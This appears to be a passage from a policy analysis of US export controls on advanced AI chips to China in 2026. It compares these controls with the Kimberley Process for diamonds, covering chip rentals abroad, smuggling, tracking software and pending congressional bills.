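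Much of the delay came from the Chinese government, which wants its technology companies to use domestic processors. In November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept H200 deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

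Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS can still license sales of the H200, but not of chips from the next generation, Blackwell. Trump has suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

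Congress may limit his discretion over chip sales. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

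### Renting chips in other countries

A company can use chips it doesn't own. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened controls on sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. This looked legal because BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the customer (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

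On 19 November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to a "significant" amount of computing power. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems. The rule also formally removed the three-group system.

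TechCrunch calculated that the threshold equals the maximum power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for a fair-sized training run. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 working at 40% of full speed would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence.

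The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS maintains that its existing rules already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that read the rules differently to report their own violations.

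BIS may have trouble defending this in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. The AI Overwatch Act has provisions on remote access, so Congress might settle the question before a judge does.

### One government decides

Buyers didn't vote on the November rule. The Commerce Department issued it, but BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Malaysia can submit comments until 19 January 2027, but its objection wouldn't block the rule. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. Kimberley Process participants would need consensus to suspend a country that let smuggled diamonds through.

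The United States does depend on a few other governments, because some of the machines that make advanced chips come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch could lose business by restricting sales there. Another of the three bills, the Match Act, would have American officials negotiate with allies for a period and then apply controls to foreign companies directly.

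China can't object formally either, but it can retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had also suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a suspension due to expire later in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate against his club, but American officials can't assume the same of China. The risk of retaliation gives them a reason to hold back even though China has no vote.

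A government that decides alone can act quickly, but it can also easily reverse its decision. In under two years the United States issued a worldwide licensing rule, abandoned it, permitted chip sales to China it had been refusing, and then restricted rentals it had appeared to allow. The Central African Republic waited eleven years for other governments to agree on its full return to the diamond trade. A Chinese buyer might only have to wait until the next summit, which makes losing access to chips less harsh but also less credible as a lasting penalty.

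### How many chips have leaked

Published evidence doesn't support a precise count of the chips smuggled into China. Since 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The investigation doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, and even a proven case would cover only one company's chips.

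Chip investigators start with better figures than diamond investigators because Nvidia has records of what it has sold and to whom, but those records don't show where the chips are now. If officials inspected a random sample of deliveries, they could estimate the share that had disappeared and give a margin of error. Nvidia's location software can't replace these inspections yet, because it covers only a little over 100,000 processors, whose owners chose to install it.

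Renting chips may well have mattered more than smuggling them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* suggests that some chips probably were diverted into China, but asks why anyone would bother when renting seemed to be lawful. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. At the October quarter's rate, licensed sales to China would bring in only $9.6 billion a year. The rule also affects Southeast Asian buyers with no Chinese customers, so Jefferies' range isn't an estimate of Chinese rentals. If the rule closes off renting, Chinese developers will have more reason to buy smuggled chips.

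### The effect on Chinese AI

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His department had just written the new rule, so he had a reason to say the controls were working. On the other side, a former congressman who opposes the controls wrote in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He blames the controls for giving Chinese suppliers an opportunity.

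Neither claim measures what Chinese developers would have achieved with unrestricted access. Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power unless the chips are equally fast, and because Beijing has refused H200s, any shortage is partly its own choice. The controls clearly didn't stop Chinese companies from training large models, since DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after the first controls.

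Delay is a more plausible effect than prevention, and a rough calculation gives some idea of its size. Take the threefold yearly fall in required computation that Scher and colleagues cite, and suppose a developer has only 1/R of the computing power that a rival used to train a model. Better algorithms would make up the difference after t years, where:

t = ln R / ln 3

A threefold shortage means a delay of one year, and a tenfold shortage about 2.1 years. The delay is shorter if the developer's chip supply grows in the meantime, and longer if its rivals keep their best methods secret. Nobody has established the value of R for China, so the formula can show roughly how the delay grows with the shortage but not how far behind China is.

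### Cutting off buyers instead of sellers

An excluded diamond producer has to find a buyer, and a dealer who asks no questions can profit from the discount. Chip controls exclude buyers instead, who then have to find someone willing to sell them chips that other customers are already queuing for. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said demand for its newest chips so far exceeded supply that the November rule wouldn't affect total revenue.

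A chip cut-off is currently stronger than a diamond ban because chips are scarce, so Nvidia can turn away Chinese customers and sell to somebody else. A diamond importer that honours a ban, by contrast, may leave its cutting factories short of stones. The chip cut-off will probably keep this advantage only while the shortage lasts. Nvidia already lobbied successfully in 2025 against a bill that would have given American companies first claim on its chips, and it would have much more reason to resist controls if it had large stocks of unsold chips.

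A chip cut-off also works only on a government that wants the chips, just as the threat of expulsion had little effect on Venezuela. Beijing has been turning away H200s that Washington was willing to sell. The comparison is imperfect, because Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without interested customers, and Beijing might want the newest models more. But Beijing can evidently tolerate some shortage, since it has been willing to hold up 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

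### A few factories and many mines

Diamonds are dug up at sites in many countries, while a few factories make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its processors but relies on other companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Because chip production is concentrated, Belfield's chip registry could start with so few companies.

The November rule uses this concentration. Factories worldwide now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has a trusted status. Designers from many countries can get that status only if BIS approves them individually. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers without such approval face immediate disruption. The Kimberley Process could not control diamonds at the source this way, because its controls have to start with thousands of diggers.

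Concentration is probably the biggest advantage chip controls have over diamond controls, and it should last for years. Belfield and Bessent both expect China to take a long time to catch up, though both support restrictions. The Townhall column cites a cautionary example. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. Chipmaking machines are probably harder to replace than satellite parts, so finding alternatives may take longer.

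The drawback is that a few suppliers can also end the exclusion. If the US government decides to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, the exclusion is largely over for that generation of chips, even if other governments object, whereas a small importer that ignores a diamond ban reopens only its own market.

### Chips that are already installed

When the Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic, the government almost immediately lost its tax revenue from legal diamond exports. A developer cut off from new chips still has its old ones, as Belfield accepts. A chip cut-off therefore starts out weaker than a diamond ban and gets stronger as the old chips age or fail, provided the excluded country can't make good replacements. The diamond ban weakened over time as smugglers established themselves.

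Rented chips are different because the provider can close an account the same day. The November rule gives BIS some influence over providers abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's existing chips can require a new licence if the data centre starts renting too much of their computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has good reason to comply, much more than a Chinese company that already owns its chips.

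Pushing Chinese companies out of foreign data centres also deprives the United States of some leverage, because it might have been able to withdraw that access quickly in a later dispute. A government that wanted to make access depend on good conduct would generally do better to rent out chips than to sell them. This advantage should last as long as customers have no equally good supply of their own.

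### Tracing chips and tracing stones

Unlike a rough diamond in a mixed parcel, a chip can carry a unique identity and report its location. Nvidia already has software for this, Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's server collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. The two newest generations of Nvidia's chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine.

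On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS could then check the chips' locations during audits. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has given no timetable and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, hasn't disclosed what happens to a firm that refuses.

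A general legal requirement is still a proposal. The Chip Security Act, the third bill attached to the defence package, would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among methods such as site inspections, statements by the owner and location signals from the chip.

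The industry's trade association called such mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes the association's position harder to defend, at least for chips whose owners cooperate. Foster also wants a later law requiring chips to have a valid licence before they can connect, which would go well beyond tracking.

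Inspections need to be unpredictable to catch an owner who doesn't cooperate. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text requires only "periodic" inspections, which could give the owner time to move chips before inspectors arrive. She says she has no legal experience, but Mtisi's account of how police and soldiers prepared Marange for official visits supports her point.

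Even a reliable location doesn't show who is using a chip, since a customer in another country can rent it. Officials would also need the data centre's customer records. Tracking still allows stronger exclusion than the Kimberley Process can achieve with a parcel of diamonds from mixed sources, and this advantage should grow as newer chips replace older ones. It will do little about chips that officials have already lost track of and whose holders won't install the software.

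### Domestic chips and downloadable models

A diamond producer shut out of the legal market can smuggle its stones, or its miners can turn to gold, but it can't create new legal customers. China, however, can try to develop its own chip suppliers. Huawei's reported shipments almost doubled in a year, and Beijing has protected the market for domestic processors by holding back the H200s. American controls weaken as Chinese factories improve. The pace of improvement depends largely on chipmaking equipment, which is why the Match Act's sponsors want to restrict more of it.

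Openly released models, such as DeepSeek's R1, are available sooner because anyone can download the weights and run them without paying for the training. The three-group rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but BIS dropped that control in November 2026. Chip controls can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied, but they can still limit how many people a country serves with it and whether the country can train a better one. A government that mainly wants AI for its hospitals or tax offices might manage for years with a downloaded model and the chips it already has.
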